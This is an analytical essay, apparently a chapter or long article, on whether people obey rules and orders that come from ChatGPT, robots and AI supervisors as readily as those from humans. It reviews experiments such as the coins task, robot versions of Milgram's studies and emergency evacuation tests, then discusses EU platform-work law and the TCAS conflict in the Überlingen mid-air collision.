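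The change came after 12 seconds, but participants did not know this in advance. Someone who stopped at once kept two dollars, while someone who waited for the plus kept at most 80 cents. The task was one of four parts of the study, and only one part, drawn at random, counted towards the bonus, so obedience cost about 30 cents on average. Before starting, participants had to work out correctly how many coins they would keep in two examples.

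The researchers told 487 participants that "the artificial intelligence ChatGPT" had chosen the rule, and 490 that a US Prolific user had. Everyone had to answer a question about who had chosen the rule before going on, and saw a reminder just before the coins appeared. The rule, the payments and the rest of the instructions were the same for both groups.

ChatGPT "chose" the rule only in the sense that it sometimes agreed to a rule the researchers had worded. On a single day in November 2025, they pasted a description of the task into 100 separate chats, using the free version with the model GPT-5 mini. They asked whether it would introduce the rule and allowed only a yes or a no. It answered yes 45 times. The human choice was similar, since 28.2 per cent of 291 people in an earlier pilot had said they would introduce the rule, also as worded by the researchers. ChatGPT's choice also depended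 on the model, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 consistently answered no to the same question.

Suri and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that more people would comply with the human's rule, but 64.3 per cent complied with ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 per cent with the human's. Participants' beliefs about the rule hardly differed either. On average, the ChatGPT group guessed that 68 per cent of people would comply, and the human group guessed 67 per cent. The groups also had similar views on how appropriate it was to follow or break the rule, and on what other people would find appropriate. In both groups, the median answer to what people should do in such situations was "always follow the rule".

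Participants followed ChatGPT's rule even though they felt less close to it than to a fellow human. They rated closeness by moving two circles, one for themselves and one for the other party, until the overlap matched the relationship. On a scale from 1 to 11, the average was 5.7 for another Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT. High trust doesn't explain their compliance either. Average trust in whoever had set the rule was just below the midpoint of a five-point scale in both groups, and attitudes towards AI did not predict who followed ChatGPT's rule. People can evidently defer to a source that they don't much trust, as some users of navigation apps do, at least when they give up little by obeying.

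Participants also rated how far they had experienced the rule "as coming from a real person rather than just from a computer system". On a scale where 3 is neutral, the human group averaged 3.43 and the ChatGPT group 2.45. This is some evidence against the belief claim, because many people in the ChatGPT group followed the rule and, on average, the group leaned towards denying that a person was behind it. But the question is about experience, and someone can experience a rule as coming from a computer while believing, on reflection, that the researchers are responsible for it. The question also doesn't specify which person, so anyone in the ChatGPT group who did sense a real person may have been thinking of the researchers, and so may some people in the human group.

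### How large an effect could the study have missed?

The percentages correspond to 313 people complying in each group, out of 487 with ChatGPT's rule and 490 in the other group. Compliance was therefore 0.4 percentage points higher with ChatGPT's rule. The standard error of this difference is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where each p is a group's compliance rate and each n is its size. This comes to about 3.1 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.6 points lower compliance with ChatGPT's rule to 6.4 points higher.

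Naming ChatGPT as the chooser probably reduces compliance in this task by less than six points, if at all, from about 64 per cent to no lower than 58. This rules out the idea that most obedience would vanish once people learned that a machine had chosen the rule, but a modest effect remains possible. At the usual standard of significance, a study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 8.6 points, and it would miss a true drop of five points more than 60 per cent of the time.

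Suri and colleagues address this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference big enough to matter. They set the limit at 6.7 points in either direction, and their result passes. The limit comes from an earlier study that used the coins task, *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026). In that study, compliance was 4.65 points lower when the researchers said that another person had chosen the rule than when they named nobody. The upper end of the 90 per cent confidence interval for that gap was 6.7 points.

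The limit is generous, because it treats as negligible a difference larger than the statistically significant one found in the earlier study. The ChatGPT result would have failed the test with a limit of 4.65 points. The earlier study's justification for the limit is that compliance in comparable experiments ranges from 58 to 65 per cent, a spread of about the same size. But those experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, so the spread is a poor guide to how much the source of a rule matters.

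The study's other measures may also show a small effect. Like the traffic-light researchers, Suri and colleagues asked participants what they would do in five scenarios about others' disapproval and five about others' conduct. Compliance was higher in the human group in all ten, by 0.3 to 5.8 percentage points. When almost everyone disapproved of rule-breaking, for example, 79.6 per cent of the human group chose to comply, against 73.9 per cent of the ChatGPT group. None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the ten results are not independent, because each participant responded to all ten scenarios. The average gap of about three points is not significant either.

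Closeness might explain the gap in compliance. In the scenarios, each step up the 11-point closeness scale went with about two points more compliance, whoever had chosen the rule. People rated ChatGPT nearly two steps less close than another participant, which would predict a gap of three or four points. The gap disappears once the researchers' statistical model controls for closeness. This is suggestive, but participants were not randomly assigned to feel close to ChatGPT, and those who do may differ in other ways. In the coins task, closeness did not significantly predict compliance.

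### The researchers behind both rules

A bigger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't change what the experiment compares. Participants agreed to take part in a study run by university researchers, who paid them. In the instructions, the researchers first told participants that there was a rule and that it was the same for everyone in the study, and then told them who had chosen it. The researchers issued the rule, and ChatGPT or the Prolific user only chose its content.

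The experiment therefore resembles the city signal whose software times each red light, not the signal a prankster put up. It tests whether people will follow a rule chosen by a machine within an arrangement that humans set up and run. They fairly clearly will when the rule is small and arbitrary.

The experiment also didn't vary whether anyone was answerable. The dependence claim is about a responsible human, but the human in the comparison group was an anonymous stranger. A participant who resented losing her coins could not ask him for reasons or get her money back from him. In both groups, the obvious people to complain to were the researchers. The stranger therefore added hardly any answerability, and a person who cares only about answerability should have behaved the same in both groups. The result is consistent with the dependence claim being false, but also with it being true and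 the researchers meeting the need for a responsible human in both groups.

Other economists deliberately rely on the researcher's authority. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) wanted to test Raz's account of deference to authority. They could not pass laws in a laboratory, so they used the experimenter as a stand-in for the state. They observe that an experimenter, like a government, sets the rules, has power over the people who are subject to them and knows more than those people do. They chose not to use rules made by other participants, who have no such standing.

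In their online experiment, one person chose how to divide money with another. The chooser didn't know at first how the choice would affect the other person, but could find out for free. Some participants received no instruction, some were told to make the choice that benefited themselves, and some were told to make a sacrifice. Participants mostly followed either instruction. They were also less interested than those without one in finding out how their choice would affect the other person, even though it could hurt that person.

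This is deference in a strict sense, because participants stopped checking facts that people without an instruction thought relevant. It also supports the objection to the ChatGPT study. If a researcher's request influences people this much, a rule in a researcher's instructions is likely to keep much of that influence, whoever the instructions name as its author. The support is indirect, because Hoeft and colleagues compared an instruction with no instruction, not an experimenter's instruction with one that came from nobody. They also accept that some people may follow an instruction only because it is convenient to have the decision made for them.

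Suri and colleagues say their result concerns abstract rules without consequences. They suggest repeating the experiment with rules that affect the rule-setter, and with rules about issues such as fairness, discrimination or safety, where they expect the nature of the rule-setter to matter more, "particularly when accountability and responsibility become salient". They also propose letting participants vote for or reject a rule-setter, and studying what happens when people deal with an AI repeatedly and can contest its decisions. Participants in the ChatGPT group did not interact with ChatGPT during the task. They only read a sentence about it, which is a much weaker encounter than taking an order from a robot in the same room.

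### Opponents, strangers and illegitimate authorities

If people never cared who set a rule, the ChatGPT result would be unsurprising, and we could learn little from it about machines in particular. The earlier coins study varied the rule-setter's political party, which many Americans feel strongly about. Suri and colleagues ran it with 8,340 people in May 2024, in the weeks before and after that November's presidential election, and in April 2025. Some participants learned that a supporter of their own party had chosen the rule, others that a supporter of the opposing party had, and a third group only that another Prolific user had. For a fourth group, the instructions named nobody, and the researchers treat this as a rule set by the experimenter.

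| Study | Stated source of the rule | Participants | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues, election study | None | 2,229 | 57.8% |
| | Supporter of the same party | 2,253 | 52.6% |
| | Supporter of the opposing party | 2,192 | 52.3% |
| | Prolific user, party not stated | 1,666 | 55.0% |
| Suri and colleagues, ChatGPT study | Prolific user | 490 | 63.9% |
| | ChatGPT | 487 | 64.3% |

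The rule-setter's party made almost no difference, even though participants felt much closer to supporters of their own party (between 7 and 8 on the same 11-point scale) than to opponents (below 3). Each group had more than two thousand people, so this null result is much more precise than the one for ChatGPT. It makes the ChatGPT result easier to believe, but also less specific to AI, since people seem to ignore most of what they learn about who chose a pointless rule.

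Participants did comply more when the instructions named no source than when they named another participant of any kind. This gap of 4.65 points was used as the limit for the equivalence test. The researchers attribute it to the experimenter's authority. If they are right, it is direct evidence that the issuer matters, though the effect is small. People would be somewhat more willing to obey the person in charge than a stranger whose rule that person passes on.

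Another possible explanation is that announcing who set the rule draws attention to how arbitrary it is. A participant who reads that another Prolific user picked the rule learns that it probably serves no purpose in the study, whereas an unexplained rule might serve one. The groups told about a partisan rule-setter also had to answer an extra question about who had set the rule, which would have drawn more attention to its arbitrariness. The gap shrinks to about 3.5 points, on the edge of statistical significance, when the comparison is limited to the group told about a Prolific user without a party and to the phases that included both groups.

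In the ChatGPT study, every group's instructions named a source for the rule, so the study cannot show whether naming ChatGPT lowers compliance, as naming a stranger seems to. The election study's figure of 57.8 per cent cannot be used for comparison, because compliance with a Prolific user's rule was 55.0 per cent in one study and 63.9 per cent in the other. This difference between nearly identical conditions is larger than any effect of the rule's source in either study.

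Closeness mattered more than party in the election study too. Of participants who felt relatively close to the rule-setter, 55.7 per cent complied, against 50.3 per cent of those who felt distant, and the pattern held for allies, opponents and strangers. Even among people who felt distant from a political opponent, 48 per cent gave up money to follow his rule. The researchers concede that the link between closeness and compliance is a correlation, but argue that closeness is more likely to affect compliance than the reverse, since a few seconds of watching coins can hardly change how someone feels about the other party. That is a fair reply on reverse causation, but a third factor could still produce both. A generally agreeable person, for example, might report feeling close to everybody and also follow rules.

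The clearest evidence that a rule's source can matter comes from a study of hypothetical rules. For *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*, Radkani, Qian and Saxe (2025) wrote 50 realistic rules, which a separate group rated from very good to very bad. They told some participants that a rule came from a legitimate authority, meaning one that is impartial, competent and benevolent, and told others that the same rule came from an illegitimate one. Participants were more likely to endorse a rule and to say they would comply with it when the authority was legitimate, whether the rule was good or bad.

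The study measured what people said they would do, and it is easier to say one would defy a bad ruler than to do it. The published abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Still, the finding need not conflict with the coins experiments. Radkani and colleagues suspect that people use what they know about an authority to work out a rule's purpose. A curfew from a fair and competent council suggests some danger at night, while the same curfew from a corrupt one suggests that the council has something to hide. Knowing who chose the rule about the minus sign tells participants little about why they should wait, so it is not surprising that they mostly disregard that information.

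If this is right, the coins task probably underestimates how much people care about the source of rules outside the laboratory, including whether it is a machine, because they can see only part of the purpose of most such rules. But the legitimacy study does not show that people need the source to be human. They might consider a machine impartial and competent, and some might think it more impartial than an official. These qualities are also separate from accountability, since people may be unable to sue a competent and impartial authority but may find it easy to vote out a biased one.

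A direct test of the dependence claim would have to vary answerability separately from who chose the rule. Half the participants might be told that a named person will answer questions about the rule and refund anyone it treats unfairly, and the other half that nobody will do either. Within each half, some would be told that a human chose the rule and others that an AI did. If people depend on answerability, compliance should be lower in the groups with nobody to turn to, whether a human or an AI chose the rule. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point fall, the experiment would need about 1,450 people on each side of the comparison, roughly three times as many as in the ChatGPT study. It would be harder still to convince the second half that nobody was answerable, since they would read this in a researcher's instructions.

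## Robots and AI supervisors that give orders

Robotics researchers have put people under more pressure than the ChatGPT experiment did, by having a robot in the same room tell them to continue with something they want to stop. Much of this work is modelled on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. A robot takes the experimenter's place, but the studies are usually run inside a university, and the participants know this.

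### Eighty minutes of renaming files

In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked people to change file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand. They said the files would be used to train a machine-learning system, and told each participant three times that they could leave at any time. Half the participants worked under an actor in a lab coat, and the rest under a Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice. Anyone who tried to stop heard a series of prods that began with "Please continue. We need more data" and ended with "The experiment requires that you continue". The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant kept insisting on leaving.

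Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, reported the results in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The study had only 27 participants. Of the 14 under the human, 12 stayed to the end (86 per cent), compared with 6 of the 13 under the robot (46 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 40-point gap runs from about 7 to 72 points.

Obedience nearly halved when the robot replaced the human, but this may not support the dependence claim. The robot was tiny, sounded like a child and gave less varied replies than the actor, and some participants thought it had broken down. A person might stop obeying such a robot without caring whether anyone was responsible for it.

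The people who stayed are just as hard to interpret, because the robot was plainly working for the researchers, who had introduced it as a machine they were testing for the engineering department. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, 76 per cent of participants considered it a legitimate authority, though they found it difficult to say why. When it announced that it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, several looked nervous or guilty. One replied, "Don't tell him that!", then apologised and said they hadn't wanted to stop the research. Although this participant was talking to the robot, they were worried about the lead researcher. Cormier and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, where they mention a possible "deflection of the authority role from the robot to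 a person".

Some participants also realised that a human was controlling the robot. An operator in the next room chose its words and gestures, because no robot of the time could have argued with participants on its own. A follow-up study, *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop, and the researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed.

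If people obey robots less because no human is responsible for them, they should obey a robot with a known operator more than one that seems to act alone. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no sign of this. Their result is only weak evidence against the dependence claim, because a study can easily miss an effect unless its groups are large. Participants may also have assumed that the university was responsible for the robot, in which case they didn't need an operator.

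*Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) compared human and robot experimenters over 33 sessions, and its results bear on whether people expect a robot to give reasons. Participants asked the human many questions and the robot none, and they let the robot finish its explanation twice as often. They felt as safe and as professionally guided with the robot as with the human. The task was simple enough that nobody needed to ask anything. Still, they followed instructions from a robot they didn't try to question, whereas the participants in Manitoba argued with theirs, offered it compromises and asked whether it could dance.

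### Electric shocks and artificial smoke

In *Obedience to robot* (2023), the Polish psychologists Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński tested whether people would obey orders to harm someone. They used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, with ten shock buttons instead of thirty. A humanoid robot gave the orders to half of the 40 participants, and a professor gave them to the other half. In each group, 90 per cent pressed all ten buttons.

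The similar results for robot and human don't establish that people obey both equally, because with two groups of 20, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 19 points in either direction. Nearly everyone obeyed, so the procedure may also have been too mild to reveal a difference that would appear in a longer one. Participants could also have assumed that the psychologists who built the apparatus would not let a robot injure anyone. If so, pressing the button showed more trust in the university's ethics than in the robot.

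*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, published in 2016 by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, is the best-known study of robot authority, and it had no experimenter in sight. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a meeting room, but it guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment badly. Then an alarm sounded, artificial smoke filled the corridor, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed it. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the door they knew.

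*People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) reports the researchers' guess that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. But the robot's label also gave its orders an obvious human source. A volunteer who read that it was an emergency guide could reasonably conclude that whoever managed the building had put it there for that purpose.

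In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) doubt that the volunteers' behaviour shows trust at all. Robinette's team had asked people afterwards whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have suggested the word to them. Weerawardhana and colleagues described a similar fire to people and asked them why they would comply. Several said that they had nowhere else to go. Another answered, "I would take a chance that the robot is part of the organisation". People who comply because they feel they have no choice aren't showing trust. The second answer is closer to taking a chance on the organisation than to having confidence in the robot.

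In one of three small studies by Weerawardhana and colleagues, 46 people watched videos of two robots giving instructions. Depending on the robot, 79 to 93 per cent would have followed it to the assembly point in a fire, but only 25 to 38 per cent would have handed over an identity document. When asked why, participants sometimes made up a job for the robot. One assumed it was there to check, for safety or security, that visitors were supposed to be in the office, although nothing in the video indicated this. This gives the belief claim some support, because nobody had prompted participants to think of an employer. However, the researchers suspect that people invented these stories to justify a decision they had already made.

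In another study, 50 people rated what a robot might add to persuade them. In the fire scenario, more of them gave the top mark to simply repeating the instruction than to any evidence or explanation. One wrote, "Being told statistics doesn't seem important when in need of evacuation." In the identity document scenario, the most popular addition was background information about why the robot was asking.

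The remaining study comes close to testing the dependence claim because it varied the "guarantor", its term for the person or organisation responsible for the robot. Another 50 people said whether they would comply with three requests, and then whether they would comply if they knew a specialist had deployed the robot. Agreement rose only slightly in the fire, from 94 to 96 per cent, when the specialist was a fire marshal. Agreement to hand over identification rose from 26 to 38 per cent when a security guard had deployed the robot, and agreement to unplug another robot's internet cable rose from 32 to 44 per cent when a maintenance officer had deployed it.

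The rise of 12 points in the last two cases is six people out of 50, or about one in six of those who had refused. Each person answered both versions of the question, one after the other, and could see what the researchers had changed. A fire marshal or security guard brings expertise as well as responsibility. When participants rated what else about the responsible organisation would persuade them, they rated specialisation in the task and a good reputation highest. Those are reasons to expect a good performance, so much of the increase may have been predictive trust. The guarantor gave one participant a new doubt, that "the robot could be lying" about who had sent it.

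### Taking the institution away

Since 2025, researchers have tried harder to separate the robot's authority from the experimenter's. *A Matter of Height* (2025) does this through timing. Participants finish a task on a computer and learn that the experiment is over. While they wait for their course credits, a robot brings them a tablet with an invitation to fill out a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers compare a short robot with a tall one by counting how many questions people agree to answer. Because the experiment has officially ended, the robot can't claim that the experiment requires them to answer. But the participants are still in the university's room, waiting for credits it owes them, so the robot's authority isn't entirely separate from the university's.

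Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, set out to build a robot that people would obey without attributing its authority to any particular person or organisation. They observe that the robots in earlier obedience studies got their authority from a human researcher, who had always introduced them as an experimenter or a coach. In one such study, an android made to look like a famous professor got people to shred documents, but only if they knew of the professor's achievements.

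Chang and colleagues began by asking 11 researchers who had secretly operated robots how they kept participants from noticing. All 11 restricted what the robot could say. Some also kept its delays short and regular, its movements steady, and its apparent senses limited. Chang and colleagues did the reverse with their own robot, which chatted freely, paused for irregular lengths of time, moved unevenly and commented on what a visitor was doing behind it. They thought people might obey such a robot more because they credited it with unusual intelligence or vaguely sensed a human presence in it.

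In Taiwan, 942 people watched videos of the robot guiding a visitor around a history museum and imagined being the visitor, because the pandemic ruled out meeting it in person. The robot then made four requests, such as to walk with it to its charger or to donate 1,000 yen to robot research. People agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from the new robot and 3.42 from an ordinary one, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). The paper's counts for the individual requests give higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, but about the same difference. Almost everyone agreed to donate, presumably because the money was imaginary.

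Participants also reported feeling less of an authority in the room with the new robot, and they were no more suspicious that somebody was controlling it. Chang and colleagues suggest that people took the question about authority to mean the museum or the researchers, and that the robot influenced them separately from that authority. They concede that people may simply have liked the new robot more because its conversation was livelier.

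The written comments are more useful for the belief claim than the averages. Most people said the decision was their own, whatever authority the robot had. But a few traced its authority to somebody else. One said it represented the museum, another that it "represented a real human". The researchers had tried to leave out every external source of authority, but some participants inferred one because the robot was standing in a museum. This would be hard to avoid, since almost any place where a robot might give orders belongs to someone.

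### Robots put in charge

If there is nearly always an institution behind a robot, the way it presents the robot may matter. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, of the University of Toronto, tested this in 2021 with 32 people and a humanoid robot called Pepper. Each participant answered memory questions and puzzles, heard a suggestion from Pepper, and then gave a final answer. In one condition, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. In the other, Pepper ran the session with no human in the room.

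Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot Pepper was about 60 per cent persuasive as a helper. When it was in charge, it was about 45 per cent persuasive with women and 25 per cent with men, though each of these two figures may describe only about eight participants, since the 32 people were split by sex and condition. Saunderson had expected authority to make the robot more persuasive. He now thinks people didn't see it as a legitimate authority, because they shared no identity with "a bag of wires and bolts" and had no history with it that could build trust.

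However, the experiment changed two things at once, because when Pepper was the boss instead of the helper, it also had no human in charge of it. Participants may have disliked taking suggestions from a robot of higher rank, or they may have accepted a hint more readily when a researcher was there to vouch for the robot. Only the second explanation would support the dependence claim.

Saunderson watched by camera as people entered the room where Pepper was in charge and looked around for a human. Most were visibly uncomfortable for about half a minute to two minutes. The belief claim predicts this kind of surprise, and Saunderson saw it during the encounter instead of hearing about it in an interview afterwards. But the participants were looking for a human in the room, which isn't quite the same as looking for one who would answer for the robot. When they found no one, they sat down and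 did as Pepper asked, and everyone finished the session.

Pepper's suggestions were also advice, and people could accept the robot's right to run the session while doubting its answers to the puzzles. Some people did roughly that in a kitchen experiment reported in *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023). A robot arm handed 38 participants ingredients for a recipe. For some it was a supervisor that gave step-by-step orders, and for others it was a trainee that waited for theirs. Once in each recipe it handed over the wrong ingredient, such as a mushroom instead of sausage. People tended to go along with the supervisor even when it was wrong. One of them checked the recipe, wondered aloud about the mistake and then put the mushroom in the pot. She carried out the order against her own judgement, much as Bocheński's lieutenant carries out the major's. But the stakes were low, since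 the stove was pretend and no real meal depended on the result, and the experimenter was behind a divider.

*Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a robot having power and deserving it. In three preregistered online experiments, 431 people made uncertain allocation decisions alongside a virtual partner. The leader controlled the final decision and the bonus. The first two experiments varied whether the robot or a human held this power. Participants were also told that the leader deserved it on grounds of competence and a fair procedure, told that the leader did not deserve it, or given no explanation. They complied more with a robot said to deserve its power than with one said not to.

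In Cao and colleagues' third experiment, participants judged legitimacy for themselves. They considered a robot leader less legitimate than a human one and complied with it less, and the difference in legitimacy statistically accounted for the difference in compliance. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A professor who introduces a robot as the experimenter gives participants a justification for its authority, which Pepper has to provide itself when it is alone in a room.

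The result also fits Radkani and colleagues' finding about human authorities, and here too competence is separate from answerability. Fair appointment is a more interesting case, because someone has to carry it out. A participant who accepts the robot for this reason may be deferring to whoever appointed it, as a new employee accepts a manager she hasn't met because the firm chose him. The experiments can't distinguish this from respect for the robot itself. They also took place on a screen, and the explanation of the leader's power had a fairly weak effect on how legitimate participants thought that power was.

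### AI supervisors at work

Employers can give a machine real power over people, which a laboratory can only imitate. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the system does not understand its role. On this view, a warehouse worker who follows a scheduling program is obeying the firm that told her to follow it.

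*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2023), by Franziska Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott, reports four experiments with 1,701 participants. People consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI rather than a human, including in the last experiment, where money depended on their choices. Participants' age and general tendency to comply without dissent also made a difference.

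The researchers attribute the effect to people perceiving less of a mind in an AI supervisor. This perception statistically accounted for the effect in the first experiment, and two later experiments examined it further by varying how much mind an AI or human supervisor seemed to have. The explanation is plausible. If a supervisor seems to understand the situation, employees who doubt an order may assume the supervisor has thought about it and has reasons for it, and give them the benefit of the doubt.

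People might refuse an AI supervisor's orders because it can't share the blame, whether or not they think it has a mind. An employee who falsifies a report on a manager's orders can later say that the manager told her to, and the manager can be disciplined for it. Blaming software is a poorer excuse because software can't be disciplined. To test whether people refuse because of blame or because they think the AI lacks a mind, a researcher could keep the AI supervisor the same and name a manager who takes responsibility for its instructions. If blame matters, more people should then comply.

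In the coins task, people obeyed ChatGPT's rule as readily as a human's, but there was no blame to share. The experiments with robot and AI supervisors support Suri and colleagues' guess that the source matters more once responsibility is at issue. An AI supervisor, like a human one, normally acts for an employer. If people resist its orders anyway, then having a responsible firm behind it doesn't make up for the missing human.

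Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni that cast doubt on the idea that a supervisor's influence comes from having a mind. If it did, a more humanlike AI should have more influence. In the first experiment, the more humanlike people found an AI agent, the less they changed their answers to trivia questions to match it. In the second, participants faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. They liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to think machines are more objective than people. In a driving simulation, participants didn't consistently obey either kind of agent.

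Both findings can be true, because her agents mostly gave advice and the supervisors gave orders. People may prefer a source that seems to have no opinions when they want a correct answer, but prefer that the order come from a person when they are told to do something wrong. She also compared two machines with each other, so her results don't show how either would have done against a human.

Few studies have directly repeated the supervisor experiments. In *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?*, Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025) outline three planned experiments comparing human and AI leaders, first in text and then as avatars, with legitimacy as one suggested explanation. The third experiment by Cao and colleagues is the closest to an independent check. It also found lower compliance with a machine leader, although the leader's instructions were not unethical.

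### A human behind the dismissal

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account or contract of someone who works through an app, such as a courier or driver. Software can still give these workers all their everyday orders. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

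Besides putting a human in the process, the directive requires platforms to give workers a contact person who can explain automated decisions, and written reasons for suspending or closing an account. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. These duties closely match what makes an issuer answerable. They fall on the company, so they protect the worker even if she never learns who wrote the software or approved its design.

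In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that it was too broad. Legislators returned to the subject in 2026 with a measure on firing decisions made by AI alone.

An employer can satisfy a rule of this kind on paper by having somebody click "approve". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud. European data protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means, and Uber said its employees had reviewed the closures. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic. The Platform Work Directive tries to prevent symbolic review by requiring that the people who oversee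 the software have the competence and authority to overrule it, and by protecting them from dismissal if they do.

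## An aircraft warning system that overrules the controller

European law now protects the people who overrule an app's software, but in an airliner the software's instructions take priority over the air traffic controller's. If the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a spoken order to climb while a controller is telling the pilot to descend, international rules require her to climb. The rule became explicit only after a collision in which one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller.

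### From a radio reply to an order

TCAS works without help from the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident bureau (BFU), describes the version in use at the time of the collision. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when interrogated. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out each one's distance from the time the reply takes, its direction from a directional antenna, and its altitude from the reply itself.

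Every second, the computer estimates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point. Time is a better guide than distance because seven miles is plenty between two aircraft closing slowly but very little between two fast jets on crossing paths. Above 20,000 feet, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. They should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. If the two aircraft are still due to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, the crew hears a "resolution advisory" such as "climb, climb", and a green arc on an instrument shows how fast to climb or descend.

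A resolution advisory is effectively an order. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilot should switch off the autopilot, begin to respond within five seconds and reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute.

The 2002 collision illustrates the timing. When the orders sounded, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, or 0.197 nautical miles per second. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives 36 seconds. The threshold was 35 seconds, but the real formula includes a margin for distance, so the order comes about a second earlier than simple division suggests. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the orders.

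Thirty-six seconds would have been long enough for the two aircraft to avoid each other. In that time, a pilot who takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach the required rate will climb or descend about 740 feet. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany, under Zurich air traffic control.

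One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. He was also guiding a late arrival into another airport from a second screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times.

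Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend because of crossing traffic. The instructor in command of the Tupolev ordered a descent before the controller had finished speaking. Just as the Tupolev started to descend, its crew heard "climb, climb" from TCAS, while the Boeing's crew heard "descend, descend".

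In the BFU's English translation, the Tupolev's copilot then reported, "It says: climb". The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down", and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The contrast between a machine ("it") and a man ("he") may come from the translation. Russian can use the same pronoun for both, and when the copilot repeated the warning later, he referred to TCAS with the same word the instructor had used for the controller.

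The controller repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's crew had obeyed TCAS at once, and they reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision. The controller didn't hear them because he had gone back to the late arrival. TCAS can reverse its orders if a crew does the opposite, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost level with each other, so the Tupolev's crew heard "increase climb". Eight seconds later the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

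Either instruction would have worked if only one crew had descended. The Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below the Tupolev, or the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing.

The instructor's decision to follow the controller rather than TCAS is weak evidence for the dependence claim. He had already begun to descend when TCAS contradicted the controller, who had sounded urgent and had given a reason. The BFU suggests that he may have had high expectations of air traffic control, doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey the controller, or not known that the other crew would receive the opposite order, but it could not decide between these explanations. Neither pilot had practised with TCAS in a simulator or, according to the airline, had ever received a real order from it. The Boeing's crew never had to choose, because the controller gave them no conflicting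 instruction.

### What the manuals and the rules required

The Tupolev's manual gave the crew some grounds for either choice. It described looking out and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. But it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS order, though a table in it listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

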